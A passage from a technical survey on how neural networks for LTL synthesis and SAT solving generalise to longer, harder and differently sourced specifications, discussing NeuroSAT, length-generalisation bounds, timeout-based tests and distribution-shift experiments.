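Schmitt and colleagues grouped their results by the number of AND gates in the circuit the network produced and found that accuracy falls as circuits grow. The cause is hard to determine, because large circuits are rare in the training data and would presumably be harder to get right even if they were common. The number of gates in the network's circuit may also differ from the number the specification requires. If a network fails on a demanding specification by producing a small, wrong circuit, that failure is counted among the results for small circuits.

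Results on the competition specifications also suggest that the networks do best where little memory is needed. On problems that both their network and Strix solved, Cosler and colleagues found an average of 0.64 latches in the network's circuits and 1.4 in those from Strix. Fewer latches are better, but the low average also means that many of the solved problems need no memory. Cosler and colleagues set the network's maximum circuit length, 128 tokens, to fit the training data. The "large" test therefore tests inputs larger than those in the training data but does not test longer outputs.

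### Running the network for longer

A classical solver takes longer on harder problems, but the circuit networks pass each token through the same number of layers whether the specification has three properties or thirty. NeuroSAT, a network for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), was an early attempt to make the amount of computation more flexible. A SAT problem is a list of clauses, such as "x1 or not x2", and the task is to find truth values for the variables that make every clause true.

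*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) represents each problem as a graph with one node for each clause and two for each variable, one for the variable and one for its negation. In each iteration, the clauses receive messages from the variables they contain, and the variables then receive messages from their clauses and their own negations. Every node follows the same learned rule at every iteration, so none of the network's parameters depend on the size of the problem, and the order of the clauses and the names of the variables make no difference. The hierarchical Transformer also ignores the order of the properties, but it treats i3 and i7 as different symbols.

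Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT with 26 iterations on random problems of 10 to 40 variables, labelled only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Each satisfiable problem was paired with an unsatisfiable one that differed by a single negation. The network correctly classified 85% of new problems with 40 variables, and Selsam and colleagues could decode a correct solution from its internal state for 70% of the satisfiable ones. On satisfiable problems with 200 variables, it solved fewer than 10% with 26 iterations and 25% with four times as many.

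Problems with more clauses were not always harder for NeuroSAT. Selsam and colleagues tested it on SAT encodings of problems about small graphs, such as colouring the nodes so that no two neighbours share a colour. These encodings had more than two and a half times as many clauses as the 40-variable problems, but NeuroSAT solved 85% of the satisfiable ones after 512 iterations.

*Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024) helps explain why extra iterations are useful. NeuroSAT changes the truth values of dozens of variables at a time in the first 30 or so iterations, then fewer than two per iteration on average. The paper writes this procedure out as an ordinary algorithm and compares it with WalkSAT, a classical method that starts from a guess and changes one variable at a time. Such a procedure can run for any number of iterations, but it can't show that a problem has no solution, so NeuroSAT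 keeps searching even when there is none.

A later benchmark, *G4SATBench* (Li, Guo and Si, 2023), gave less encouraging results. Li and colleagues retrained NeuroSAT and several similar networks on seven kinds of problem at different sizes. The networks did poorly on problems larger than their training data and relatively better on smaller ones. They behaved like a greedy search, changing variable assignments to satisfy more clauses, and could get stuck on a wrong answer. They showed little sign of having learned backtracking, which most modern SAT solvers use.

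In the same benchmark, Li and colleagues also trained networks directly on the larger problems, a control that the synthesis experiments lack. In one setting, NeuroSAT solved 79.8% of satisfiable random problems with 10 to 40 variables after training on that range, but only 37.3% of those with 40 to 200 variables after training on that larger range. Much of the loss on larger problems can therefore occur even without a change of distribution. For synthesis, nobody has reported how a network trained on specifications as large as those in the "large" set would do on that set, so there is no way to tell how much of the 26.5-point fall comes from unfamiliar size and how much from harder problems.

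In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) used two iterations per variable, so larger problems got more iterations. They trained on random problems with up to 256 variables, and performance was worse at 1,024. They also estimated how many clauses per variable each method can handle as problems become very large. With three variables in each clause, random problems stop being solvable at about 4.27 clauses per variable. The best classical method works up to about 4.2, and NeuroSAT up to about 3.8. With four variables in each clause, the solvability limit is about 9.93, and the classical method works up to 9.8 and NeuroSAT up to at most 8.1. Extra iterations help, but these networks still fall well short of classical search on large problems.

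Transformers can use the same idea. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes a network that applies the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder inputs. On tasks such as addition and copying, it handled inputs longer than those it was trained on better than ordinary Transformers did. The circuit networks have no such loop, so they can use more computation on a problem only by generating more candidate circuits.

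### Theories of length generalisation

Researchers have also studied more generally when Transformers trained on short inputs work on longer ones, and found that it depends heavily on the task. Transformers that learn to count, sort, or copy strings without repeated symbols usually succeed on longer inputs. On addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s), they usually fail as soon as the input exceeds the training length.

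*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) offers an explanation called the RASP-L conjecture. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations resemble what a Transformer can easily learn to do. According to the conjecture, Transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. Counting has such a program, but nobody knows of one for parity in its usual form. The paper used the conjecture to find ways of training Transformers to generalise well on parity and addition. However, *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large Transformer won't necessarily find the short program easily, because it starts out mixing many computations chaotically.

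The conjecture doesn't specify how long the training inputs have to be. Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that Transformers generalise once the training length passes a finite threshold, but they did not determine that threshold. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) gave the first estimates of it in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. In the cases they analysed, a Transformer generalises when its behaviour on shorter inputs from the training range can simulate its internal behaviour on a long input. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) cites growing evidence that a larger model or more examples often make little difference to length generalisation.

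*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives the most detailed result on the trade-off. The result applies to networks that compute with limited numerical precision and have no position codes. Such a network behaves like a simple automaton that never returns to a state once it has left it. A similar automaton can track whether a trained network and the correct function have disagreed yet. No path through this second automaton has more than some number C of moves, so if the network and the function agree on every string up to length C, they agree on all strings.

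Suppose the task is to say whether a string of a's and b's contains at least fifteen a's. For strings of up to fourteen letters, the answer is always "no". A network that always answers "no" fits training data limited to these strings perfectly, and training on more of them can't correct it.

Henry and colleagues also derive what happens just above the threshold. Let the training data be N random strings of up to K letters from an alphabet of s letters. With high probability, the error on longer strings is at most

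ρB / (N · a(K)), where a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s.

Here ρ is s/(s − 1), and B depends mainly on the sizes of the trained network and of the smallest network that computes the right answer. With s = 2 and C = 15, a(K) is 1/32,768 when K is 15, so the bound requires 32,768 times as many examples as it would for very long strings. When K is 30, a(K) is about 0.57 and the factor drops to 1.75. Doubling the length of the examples from 15 to 30 therefore helps far more than doubling their number. Beyond K = 30, longer examples bring little further improvement, so adding more examples matters more.

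None of these results covers synthesis. Henry and colleagues assume that some network of the kind they study computes the right answer exactly at every length. No Transformer can do that for LTL synthesis. The circuit networks begin with a verdict, realizable or unrealizable, which they compute in time polynomial in the length of the formula, and the problem provably takes longer than that in the worst case. The networks in the theory can't even tell whether a long string is a well-formed formula, because that requires counting operators and arguments without limit. (Tree codes avoid this particular problem, since a parser works out the structure before the network receives the formula.)

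The theory doesn't give usable numbers either. Henry and colleagues' formula for C includes a constant that depends on numerical precision. Even with that constant set to 1, the formula gives about 377 million tokens for a network with eight layers and about forty symbols, roughly the size of the part of Cosler and colleagues' solver that reads specifications. This is an upper bound, and real networks often generalise from much shorter inputs, so the theory can't show whether a limit of ten guarantees was enough. For networks with greater precision, Henry and colleagues cite a proof that bounds of this kind are uncomputable in the worst case.

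The theory is only a rough guide, but it fits the experiments quite well. If a network can handle each property with a fixed routine and then combine the results simply, adding properties should do limited damage, which is consistent with the gradual decline on the "large" set. If the properties constrain one another, so that the amount of planning grows with their number, a fixed routine won't be enough. Every network that Hahn and colleagues tried failed on just four overlapping "untils".

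The theory also suggests that a network may learn more from a few longer specifications than from many extra short ones. Similarly, Cosler and colleagues believe that training on merged properties helps their network handle even larger ones, but they don't compare it with a network trained without them. However, Strix is most likely to time out on long specifications, so the generator can't easily produce them.

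## Tests on specifications that defeated the classical solver

Researchers have tested trained networks on difficult problems by using the specifications that the generators discard when the classical solver times out. They check the network's answers to each one with a model checker, so the test needs no reference solution.

| Network | Timeout | Ordinary test set | Timed-out specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
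| Hahn and colleagues, traces | Spot, 60 seconds | 96.8% | 83% |
| Schmitt and colleagues, circuits, beam size 16 | Strix, 120 seconds | 78.7% | 31.1% |
| Cosler and colleagues, circuits | Strix, 120 seconds | 84.2% | 33% |

For the trace test, Hahn and colleagues collected 5,704 combinations of textbook patterns on which Spot had run for over a minute without finding a trace. The training formulas had taken Spot at most one second each. The network needed 15 seconds on average on a single processor. Its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 83%. The test formulas were also up to twice the training length, so the drop reflects both length and difficulty. Some of them may have no satisfying trace, so the network's accuracy on the solvable ones is at least 83%.

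Every LTL specification has a correct circuit for either the system or the environment, though it may be too large for the network to write. Nobody knows whether the system or the environment wins a timed-out specification until some solver finds an answer. Cosler and colleagues describe their timed-out specifications as significantly harder than the training data but not larger. Accuracy was 51 points lower on them than on the ordinary test set. It fell by only 26.5 points on the "large" set, whose specifications have nearly three times as many properties as usual. Size may still explain part of the 51-point drop, because timed-out specifications probably tend to be near the upper size limits.

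The 2021 network solved 12.6% of the timed-out specifications with one attempt and 31.1% with sixteen, about 2.5 times as many. On the ordinary test set, sixteen attempts solved only 1.5 times as many specifications as one.

These specifications are also close to ones that Strix could solve. Because the generator adds one pattern at a time, a timed-out specification is usually a solved one plus one more assumption or guarantee. The old solution will sometimes still work, though how often is unknown. For example, if Adam has a winning counter-strategy and the generator adds an assumption that the counter-strategy already satisfies, Adam still wins with the same circuit, even if Strix now takes hours to establish this.

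### What a timeout measures

A timeout means that one program, in one version and configuration, did not finish on one machine. The problem may still have an easy answer. For example, the formula F a1 ∧ F a2 ∧ … ∧ F a20 requires each of twenty signals to come on at least once. A trace with all twenty on at the first step satisfies it. But any automaton for this formula must track which signals have already come on, which takes at least 2^20 states, or about a million. Hahn and colleagues' trace generator builds the automaton before searching it for a trace, while a network that guesses the trace directly skips that step. Their formulas use only six signals but have more complicated patterns, so they could also have easy answers and large automata.

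Which specifications time out depends heavily on the tool. Cosler and colleagues ran Strix on the 1,075 specifications from the 2022 competition on one computing cluster, where it solved 821 with a limit of two minutes each and 858 with a limit of an hour each. On a different cluster it solved 833 in two minutes. All the configurations of Strix together, including those entered in the competition, solved 919. Allowing thirty times as long therefore added 37 specifications, and pooling configurations added another 61. Strix usually can't solve in an hour what it hasn't solved in two minutes, so the exact time limit may matter less than the choice of tool and settings. Strix also solved 116 specifications that no other solver in the comparison could, so a dataset labelled with a different tool would have had different timeouts.

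The test is also one-sided, because it uses only specifications that the classical tool failed to solve. The competition results allow a comparison in both directions. The 2024 network solved 31 (14%) of the 217 specifications that Strix could not solve in an hour, while Strix solved about 515 (73%) of the 701 that the network could not.

### Twenty specifications that no classical tool solved

Cosler and colleagues also looked for competition specifications that only a network could solve. They pooled their own runs of Strix and BoSy with the results of all the tools in the 2022 competition, where each tool had an hour per specification. These tools solved 945 specifications and left 130 unsolved. Several versions of the new network together solved 20 of the 130, which Cosler and colleagues call "novel solves". The 2021 network would have added no novel solves.

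The descriptions in the paper add up to 19 specifications, all of them unrealizable:

- 17 are arbiters for three clients that must at some point grant two clients at once, a fixed number of steps (from 6 to 16) after certain requests.
- One is an arbiter for six clients with a similar requirement but no fixed delay.
- One is a load balancer with six grants that must give two of them at once at step 5.

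Most are the largest members of their families in the competition library. Cosler and colleagues print one of the three-client arbiters in full. It allows at most one grant at a time, but it also contains a requirement of the form G ((r0 ∧ X r1) → X … X (g0 ∧ g1)), and similar ones for the other pairs of clients. Adam can win by keeping all three requests on forever, because Eve must then eventually grant two clients at once. Written as a circuit, with the grants as inputs and the requests as outputs, this counter-strategy is tiny:

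```
aag 3 3 0 3 0   3 inputs, 0 latches, 3 outputs, 0 AND gates
2               input g0
4               input g1
6               input g2
1               output r0, always on
1               output r1, always on
1               output r2, always on
```

This circuit is correct whether the delay is 6 steps or 16, though the network may have produced a different one. A classical tool's work can grow quickly with the delay, k. To determine when two grants are due, the tool may have to track which of the last k steps contained the critical pair of requests. For a single pair of clients, that gives up to 2^k combinations, which is 64 for a delay of 6 and 65,536 for a delay of 16. This is presumably why the classical tools failed on the largest members of the family.

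The network had also been trained on requirements like this, because the generator took its patterns from the same competition library. The 12-property training example that Cosler and colleagues print includes a guarantee of the same form: if i2 comes on and i3 follows one step later, then o3 and o0 must both be on a fixed number of steps after that. Cosler and colleagues conclude that even problems that are very demanding for classical tools contain patterns that a network can recognise and exploit. That seems right, but a much simpler program, which tries a few constant circuits for Adam and model-checks each one, would also have solved the printed arbiter. The novel solves therefore show that the network can guess an easy answer when the search is too large for classical tools, but not that it can solve problems with complicated answers.

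### Why unrealizable specifications may be easier

The 2021 network's advantage on unrealizable specifications in its ordinary test set grew with the number of attempts.

| Specifications | Correct, beam size 1 | Correct, beam size 16 | Identical to Strix's circuit, beam size 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable | 50.8% | 70.7% | 52.6% |
| Unrealizable | 55.4% | 86.7% | 39.0% |

The network reproduced Strix's circuit less often on unrealizable specifications than on realizable ones, but it was correct more often. This suggests that unrealizable specifications tend to have more correct answers that the network can find. That is plausible because Eve has to meet every guarantee, while Adam only has to respect the assumptions (at most three) and break one guarantee.

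Schmitt and colleagues suggest that the network could be especially useful for predicting unrealizability. This makes the results on timed-out specifications harder to interpret, because if most of the solved ones are unrealizable, the 31% and 33% could come largely from simple counter-strategies like the one above. Researchers could check this by counting how many of the solved specifications are unrealizable, since a verified circuit proves whether its specification is realizable.

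### Whether the reason for a timeout matters

On one view, any verified answer to a problem that defeated the classical tool is a gain, because someone who needs a circuit has little reason to care why Strix failed to find one. Hahn and colleagues say that their network does not necessarily outperform classical algorithms across the board, but they argue that its predictions are still a valuable addition because they are easy to check. Schmitt and colleagues likewise present their 31.1% as evidence of practical gains.

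This is a good argument for using the networks, but Cosler and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that their network generalises to more challenging specifications. For that to be true, the timed-out specifications have to be harder for more than just Strix. The best evidence that they are is the drop in the network's accuracy, from 84.2% on the ordinary test set to 33% on the timed-out specifications. If these were hard only for Strix, the network should have done about as well on them as on the ordinary test set. The network therefore seems to generalise to some harder specifications, though with a large loss of accuracy. It is still unclear how hard the solved third are, since they may be the easiest of the set.

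### Measuring difficulty without a timeout

Researchers can estimate how hard a random Boolean satisfiability problem is from its ratio of clauses to variables, without relying on one tool's running time. Random problems with three variables per clause almost always have a solution below the previous section's limit of about 4.27 clauses per variable, and almost never above it. This abrupt change is called a phase transition. Solvers typically need the most search near the limit, because solutions are plentiful far below it and contradictions are easy to find far above it.

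*Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) tests language models on logical problems written as sentences. It recommends using only problems from the transition region, which it defines as the settings at which between 35% and 65% of problems are satisfiable. Outside this region, a model can usually guess the answer from the number of constraints.

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, applied the idea to general-purpose models. They generated about 5,000 random formulas with at most ten variables and presented them as puzzles about ordering food for a group. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well far from the transition but solved only about 10% of the problems near it. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did better near the transition than the other models did far from it. Ten variables have only 1,024 possible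 assignments, which a program can check almost instantly, so even the problems near the transition were not hard in absolute terms.

Hazra and colleagues also counted the solutions to each satisfiable formula. R1's accuracy hardly depended on this number, but the other models were more accurate on formulas with many solutions, both near the transition and away from it. Having many correct answers should help a model less if it searches systematically than if it relies on lucky guesses.

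Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) show in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* that phase-transition tests can also mislead. They gave twelve models random formulas with 75 variables. Most of the models called nearly every formula satisfiable, so their accuracy was close to 100% at 3.5 clauses per variable and close to zero at 5 or more. A model's accuracy in either range therefore depended mostly on the answer it usually gave.

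To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues took unsatisfiable formulas and made a small edit to each, such as negating one variable in one clause, that made it satisfiable. A model scored only if it classified both formulas in a pair correctly, so always answering "satisfiable" would score 0% and guessing at random would score 25%. GPT-5 scored 79% on formulas with 25 variables. On formulas with 50 variables it scored 35%, and only about a fifth of its runs finished in time. It still did well with 50 variables when each clause had only two variables, a version of the problem that classical algorithms solve quickly. So the number of variables alone can't explain the failure, though formulas with shorter clauses also take less text. GPT-5 is older than GPT-5.5, the model that outscored ltlsynt on the competition library, so these results don't show what current models can do.

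The paired test would be easy to apply to LTL synthesis, even though LTL synthesis has no single setting like the number of clauses per variable and competition specifications aren't random. The 2021 generator already produces suitable pairs, which differ only in the last guarantee. Researchers could count a pair as solved only if the network gives a correct circuit for both. This would show whether the network responds to the guarantee that changes the verdict or only to a familiar kind of specification.

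The size of the smallest correct circuit is another possible measure of difficulty, and it applies to any single specification. The printed arbiter is trivial by this measure, because it needs no latches or gates. Proving that no smaller circuit exists can take a lot of computation, but the size of any verified circuit is an upper limit on the minimum. The 2024 network can write at most 128 tokens, so every specification it solved where the classical solver timed out has a fairly small solution.

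A small solution can still be hard to find if very few circuits of that size are correct, so it would help to count the solutions too. The delay formula from the previous section, G (r ↔ X X X X X g), allows a simple test. A version with k "next" operators needs exactly k latches, and after the first k steps only one behaviour is correct. Researchers could therefore make the problem harder by a known amount without running any solver.

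## Tests on specifications from a different source

Longer and harder test specifications still come from the generator that made the training data, so they consist of familiar parts, but an engineer's specification may contain unfamiliar ones. Researchers have also tested networks on specifications from a different generator and on specifications that people wrote.

### Swapping the generators

Hahn and colleagues ran the best-controlled test, on the easier task of finding a trace. They trained one network on combined textbook patterns and another on random formulas, using datasets with matching sizes and vocabulary, then tested each network on formulas from the other dataset.

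| Trained on | Tested on | Correct | Identical to Spot's trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Patterns | 96.8% | 69.1% |
| Random formulas | Patterns | 24.7% | 1.0% |
| Patterns | Random formulas | 38.5% | 0.5% |

The network trained on patterns solves nearly all of the pattern formulas, so they can't be too hard for a network of this kind. The other network's 72-point deficit must therefore come from its training data.

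The network trained on random formulas did much better when tested on the textbook patterns one at a time. It solved 45 of the 55 patterns that the generator combines, or 82%. If it had an independent 82% chance of handling each pattern in a conjunction, it would solve about 25% of conjunctions of seven patterns, and the generator joins up to eight. This estimate is rough, since the patterns share six signals and can constrain one another, but it suggests that performance dropped mostly because the network had to satisfy several patterns at once, rather than because the individual patterns were unfamiliar.

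Hahn and colleagues also tested both networks on 80 human-written patterns from three other published collections. The network trained on random formulas solved 69, and the one trained on textbook patterns solved 40. *Deep Learning for Temporal Logics*, by Schmitt, Hahn and colleagues, gives pooled scores of 84.4% and 50.0%, but the first also counts the 55 textbook patterns. The network trained on textbook patterns did worse probably for two reasons. Its 55 templates, though realistic, cover a narrow range of formulas. The pattern generator also usually keeps adding patterns until the formula is long, so the training data contained few short formulas made of a single pattern.

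### Whether the networks learned what the formulas mean

When the networks were tested on formulas from a different source than their training data, their correct answers almost never matched Spot's. On the pattern test, 71% of the correct traces from the network trained on patterns were identical to Spot's, compared with 4% for the network trained on random formulas. Hahn and colleagues take this as further evidence that their networks learned the semantics of LTL rather than learning to imitate the program that generated the data.

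This rules out pure imitation, but that is a weak conclusion, because many formulas have a huge number of correct traces. Any trace in which a occurs at some point satisfies F a. One of the two pattern formulas that Hahn and colleagues print as examples is satisfied by a trace in which every signal stays off forever, since its requirements apply only once some signal comes on. A network could get such formulas right by falling back on a simple default answer. Matching Spot's answer is much harder, because every token has to agree. When formulas are too hard for a network, exact matches should therefore disappear well before correct answers do, whether or not the network has learned what the operators mean.

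The 80 single patterns support this reading. They also came from a different source than the training data, yet 57 of the 69 correct traces from the network trained on random formulas were identical to Spot's. Leaving the training distribution therefore does not by itself produce a large gap between the two accuracies. The gap probably depends more on how long the answers are and how many different answers would be correct.

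The scores also count against the stronger claim that the networks fully learned the semantics. "Until" means the same thing in a random formula as in a textbook pattern, so a network that had fully learned its meaning should not lose three quarters of its accuracy when the source of the specifications changes. Still, the networks seem to have learned something about meaning that transfers, since arbitrary text would hardly ever satisfy a conjunction of several patterns. Researchers could find out how much by measuring how often a fixed trace, such as the one with every signal off, would have been correct.

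### Specifications that people wrote

For circuits, the main test of this kind uses the competition library. Schmitt and colleagues collected 346 specifications from SYNTCOMP 2020 and kept the 145 that had at most five inputs, five outputs and twelve properties, with no more than 25 nodes in any property. With sixteen attempts, their network solved 67.6% of these, against 78.7% of its own test set. With one attempt, the results were almost equal, at 51.7% of the competition specifications and 53.1% of the test set. Extra attempts helped less on the competition specifications, perhaps because these divide more sharply into ones the network solves on the first attempt and ones it can't solve at all.

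Schmitt and colleagues also tested the network on Smart Home, a set of household automation specifications added to the competition library in 2021. Cosler and colleagues tested their later network on the whole 2022 library and two subsets of it.

| Network | Test set | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | SYNTCOMP 2020, within size limits | 67.6% |
| 2021 | SYNTCOMP 2022, all 1,075 | 21.8% |
| 2021 | Smart Home, within size limits | 47.6% |
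| 2021 | Smart Home, all | 11.1% |
| 2024 | SYNTCOMP 2022, at most 12 properties of 30 nodes each | 65.8% |
| 2024 | SYNTCOMP 2022, at most 30 properties of 70 nodes each | 54.5% |
| 2024 | SYNTCOMP 2022, all 1,075 | 34.83% |

The later network solves 374 specifications in the full library, compared with about 234 for the earlier one, even though it scores slightly lower within its training limits (65.8% against 67.6%). Its limits are wider, so the filtered score includes larger specifications. When the size filter depends on each solver's training limits, the filtered score can stay level while the solver becomes much more useful.

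The wider filter excludes at least 389 specifications, or 36% of the library, as too large. The 2024 network solved 374 specifications in the whole library and 54.5% of the specifications within the wider limits, so at most 686 can lie within those limits. The network presumably could not have solved some of the excluded specifications, because its training data contain names for at most fifteen inputs and fifteen outputs.

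The filtered score measures how well the network handles human-written specifications when size is not the obstacle, so it is the right one for testing the effect of source. The full score is closer to what an engineer would want to know, since an engineer can't usually shrink a specification to suit the solver. But a failure on the full set could be due to size, difficulty, source or some combination. The filtered score has a milder version of the same problem, because small specifications are probably easier on average, for classical tools as well as for networks.

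### How foreign the competition specifications are

Cosler and colleagues count the competition library as out of distribution and call the result on its small specifications remarkable generalisation. But their generator took its patterns from the same 1,075 specifications, with the same 30-node limit as the small test set, so nearly every assumption and guarantee in that test set should also be a training pattern, apart from the names of its signals. The 600,000 training examples contain over three million properties built from about 7,400 patterns, so an average pattern appears in training hundreds of times.

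Schmitt and colleagues were aware of the overlap in their data, but argue that the test is still worthwhile because the generator is unlikely to reassemble a competition specification. This is surely right for all but the shortest specifications. The generator chooses from 6,841 guarantee patterns, so a particular set of three comes up about once in 50 billion draws, even before the signal names have to match. The network therefore can't be reproducing memorised solutions to whole specifications.

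The competition specifications therefore test whether the network can handle new combinations of familiar parts. These combinations differ from those in the training data because an engineer chooses guarantees that together describe one device, while the generator picks them at random and controls only whether the result is realizable. However, the test doesn't show how the network would do on kinds of requirements that nobody had submitted to the competition.

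Smart Home comes closer to testing this, because Schmitt and colleagues took no patterns from it. The same network, under the same size limits, solved 67.6% of the competition specifications and 47.6% of the Smart Home ones. *Deep Learning for Temporal Logics* reports a larger difference, 66.8% against 40.0%, averaged over five training runs. Either unfamiliar patterns or harder specifications would explain the difference. The Smart Home set is also tiny. The reported percentages fit a set of 21, of which the network solved ten, so a single specification moves the score by almost five points. Averaging over five training runs doesn't fix this, because each run is tested on the same 21 specifications.

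Even this small test is no longer reliable for the later network, because the patterns used to train it presumably include those from Smart Home. Smart Home had been in the competition library for a year when Cosler and colleagues mined the 2022 edition. A better test would leave out one family of specifications at a time, for instance by mining no patterns from arbiters and then testing on arbiters. Arbiters would be especially informative because they account for nearly all of the network's novel solves.

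### Density shift and support shift

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, examined the effect of source in a setting small enough to control completely. They enumerated about seven million programs, each an arithmetic expression in one variable x with at most six operators, built from the four basic operations and five functions (sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root). The solver, a small Transformer, receives 1,000 input-output pairs and has to write a program that reproduces them all, a task known as programming by example.

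Because they had every program, Voigt and colleagues could measure how far each test program was from the training data. They used two distances:

- For structure, they cut each program's syntax tree into small overlapping pieces, counted the pieces, and compressed the counts into 32 numbers. Two programs are close if they share many pieces.
- For behaviour, they evaluated each program on a fixed grid of inputs, rescaled the outputs to a common mean and spread, and again compressed the result into 32 numbers. Two programs are close if their graphs have similar shapes. The programs x and x + x are at distance zero, since rescaling removes the factor of two.

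These distances distinguish two kinds of change in the data. The support of a distribution is the set of programs to which it gives a probability above zero. In a density shift, the training and test distributions have the same support but different probabilities, so familiar kinds of program become more or less common. In a support shift, the test programs come from a region that the training data does not cover.

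For the density shift, Voigt and colleagues drew three training sets of a million programs each. They sampled one evenly over the space of structures, another evenly over the space of behaviours, and the third, which they call diverse, evenly over the distinct functions that the programs compute. The scores are for a single attempt.

| Training set | Diverse test | Behaviour test | Structure test |
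|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Even over behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Even over structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

A density shift can evidently reduce accuracy a lot. The network trained evenly over behaviours was by far the best on tests like its training data, but it lost two thirds of its accuracy on the others. The network trained on the diverse set scored nearly the same on every test, and it beat the structure-trained network on tests like that network's own training data. Anyone who expected the source to change would have chosen the wrong training set by comparing accuracy on held-out data from the same source.

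For the support shift, the networks were trained only on the 80% of programs nearest the centre of each space, then tested on new programs from inside and outside that region. On unfamiliar structures, success with one attempt fell from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative drop of about 30%. With ten attempts, the drop was still 27%. On unfamiliar behaviours, success with one attempt stayed at 13.1%. Larger networks did better throughout, but each gain of the same size needed several times more computation, and the gap for unfamiliar structures did not close.

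Unlike the experiment on density, the experiment on support compares one network's results on two test regions. Any difference might therefore arise because programs with unusual structures are harder to find, even for a network trained on similar ones. The shift is also fairly mild, since programs outside the training region use the same ten or so symbols and have the same length limit.

Voigt and colleagues also measured the distance from each test program to its nearest neighbour in the training data. When the test came from a different distribution, the programs that the networks solved were on average closer to the training data than the ones they failed on. For the diverse network on the diverse test, the distances hardly differed. Voigt and colleagues suggest that the networks work partly by fuzzy retrieval, interpolating between training examples instead of composing a program from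 first principles. That would explain the pattern, but distant programs might again be harder.

In programming by example, the network takes the behaviour as input and outputs the program. If the result carried over to circuits, a network would cope with an unfamiliar specification if some familiar circuit satisfied it, but would struggle if every correct circuit had an unfamiliar structure. The findings on difficult specifications fit this quite well, since the only arbiter that Cosler and colleagues print from those no classical tool solved has a trivial counter-strategy. But the analogy is loose, because a list of numbers looks much the same whatever function produced it, while a network can misinterpret an unfamiliar LTL formula before it starts on the circuit.

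Voigt and colleagues also acknowledge that their networks have at most eight layers, that one-variable arithmetic is far simpler than a general programming language, and that the networks write each program without working through intermediate steps first. They did not test whether written reasoning would help with unfamiliar structures.

The distinction between density shift and support shift is less sharp for LTL than it sounds. With a matched vocabulary, a random generator can in principle produce any conjunction of textbook patterns, so moving from random formulas to patterns is a density shift, even though a training set of any feasible size would almost never include such a conjunction. Moving from patterns to random formulas is a support shift, because most random formulas are not conjunctions of patterns, yet accuracy was higher in that direction. Similarly, the training generator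 could have produced many of the small competition specifications, but not the larger ones or any new Smart Home patterns. A specification's distance from the nearest training examples probably predicts success better than whether its probability under the training distribution is exactly zero.

### A network that passes on one sampler and fails on another

The most striking failure under a density shift is on a very simple logical task. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained the language model BERT on problems made up of facts, rules and a query. For example, given the facts A and B and the rules "A and B imply C" and "C implies D", the query D is true, and proving it takes two steps. The problems have at most 30 statements and need at most six steps.

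A version of BERT with parameters set by hand solved every problem, with each layer after the first carrying out one step of deduction. This proves that BERT has the capacity for the task, so any failure after training is a failure to learn.

They then generated training data in two ways. The "rules first" sampler picks facts and rules at random and works out which statements follow. The "labels first" sampler decides at random which statements will be true and then picks facts and rules to match. Both can produce every problem in the space, so switching between them changes only how likely each problem is (a pure density shift). The table gives accuracy by the number of steps a problem requires.

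| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Labels first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

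Training on both samplers fixed the failure on those two, but not on a third that differed only slightly from one of them. Some of the more hopeful results on mixed training data are therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than they seem. When Lample and Charton added forward examples to their integration data, the gap on the forward test nearly disappeared, but the test examples then came from a source the model had trained on.

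Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to what they call statistical features, simple properties of a problem that correlate with its answer. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have the answer "true". In the "rules first" data, most problems with more than 40 rules have that answer. A network can exploit many such correlations at once, and their strength varies between samplers even though the logic stays the same. Zhang and colleagues removed the correlation with the number of rules from one dataset, but argue that there are far too many such features to remove them all. The published version of *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2023) adds that T5, another language model, behaves similarly.

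The paper concludes that BERT has not learned to reason. This is hard to dispute for the network trained on "labels first" data, whose accuracy on the other sampler was already near chance at two steps. The case is less clear for the network trained on "rules first" data, which stayed above 99% on the unfamiliar sampler for problems of up to two steps and failed badly only on the deepest ones. It may have learned to deduce for a few steps and relied on correlations beyond that.

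Similar correlations exist in LTL synthesis. Adding a guarantee never makes an unrealizable specification realizable, and adding an assumption never makes a realizable one unrealizable. A network could therefore predict realizability better than chance by counting guarantees and assumptions. This may explain some of the 2021 network's correct verdicts, which it gave on 91.4% of specifications, but counting can't produce a correct circuit. Because the network outputs its verdict before the circuit, a verdict based on a correlation that fails on specifications from a new source would make the whole answer wrong, even if the network could have built the right circuit.

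### Changing the family of satisfiability problems

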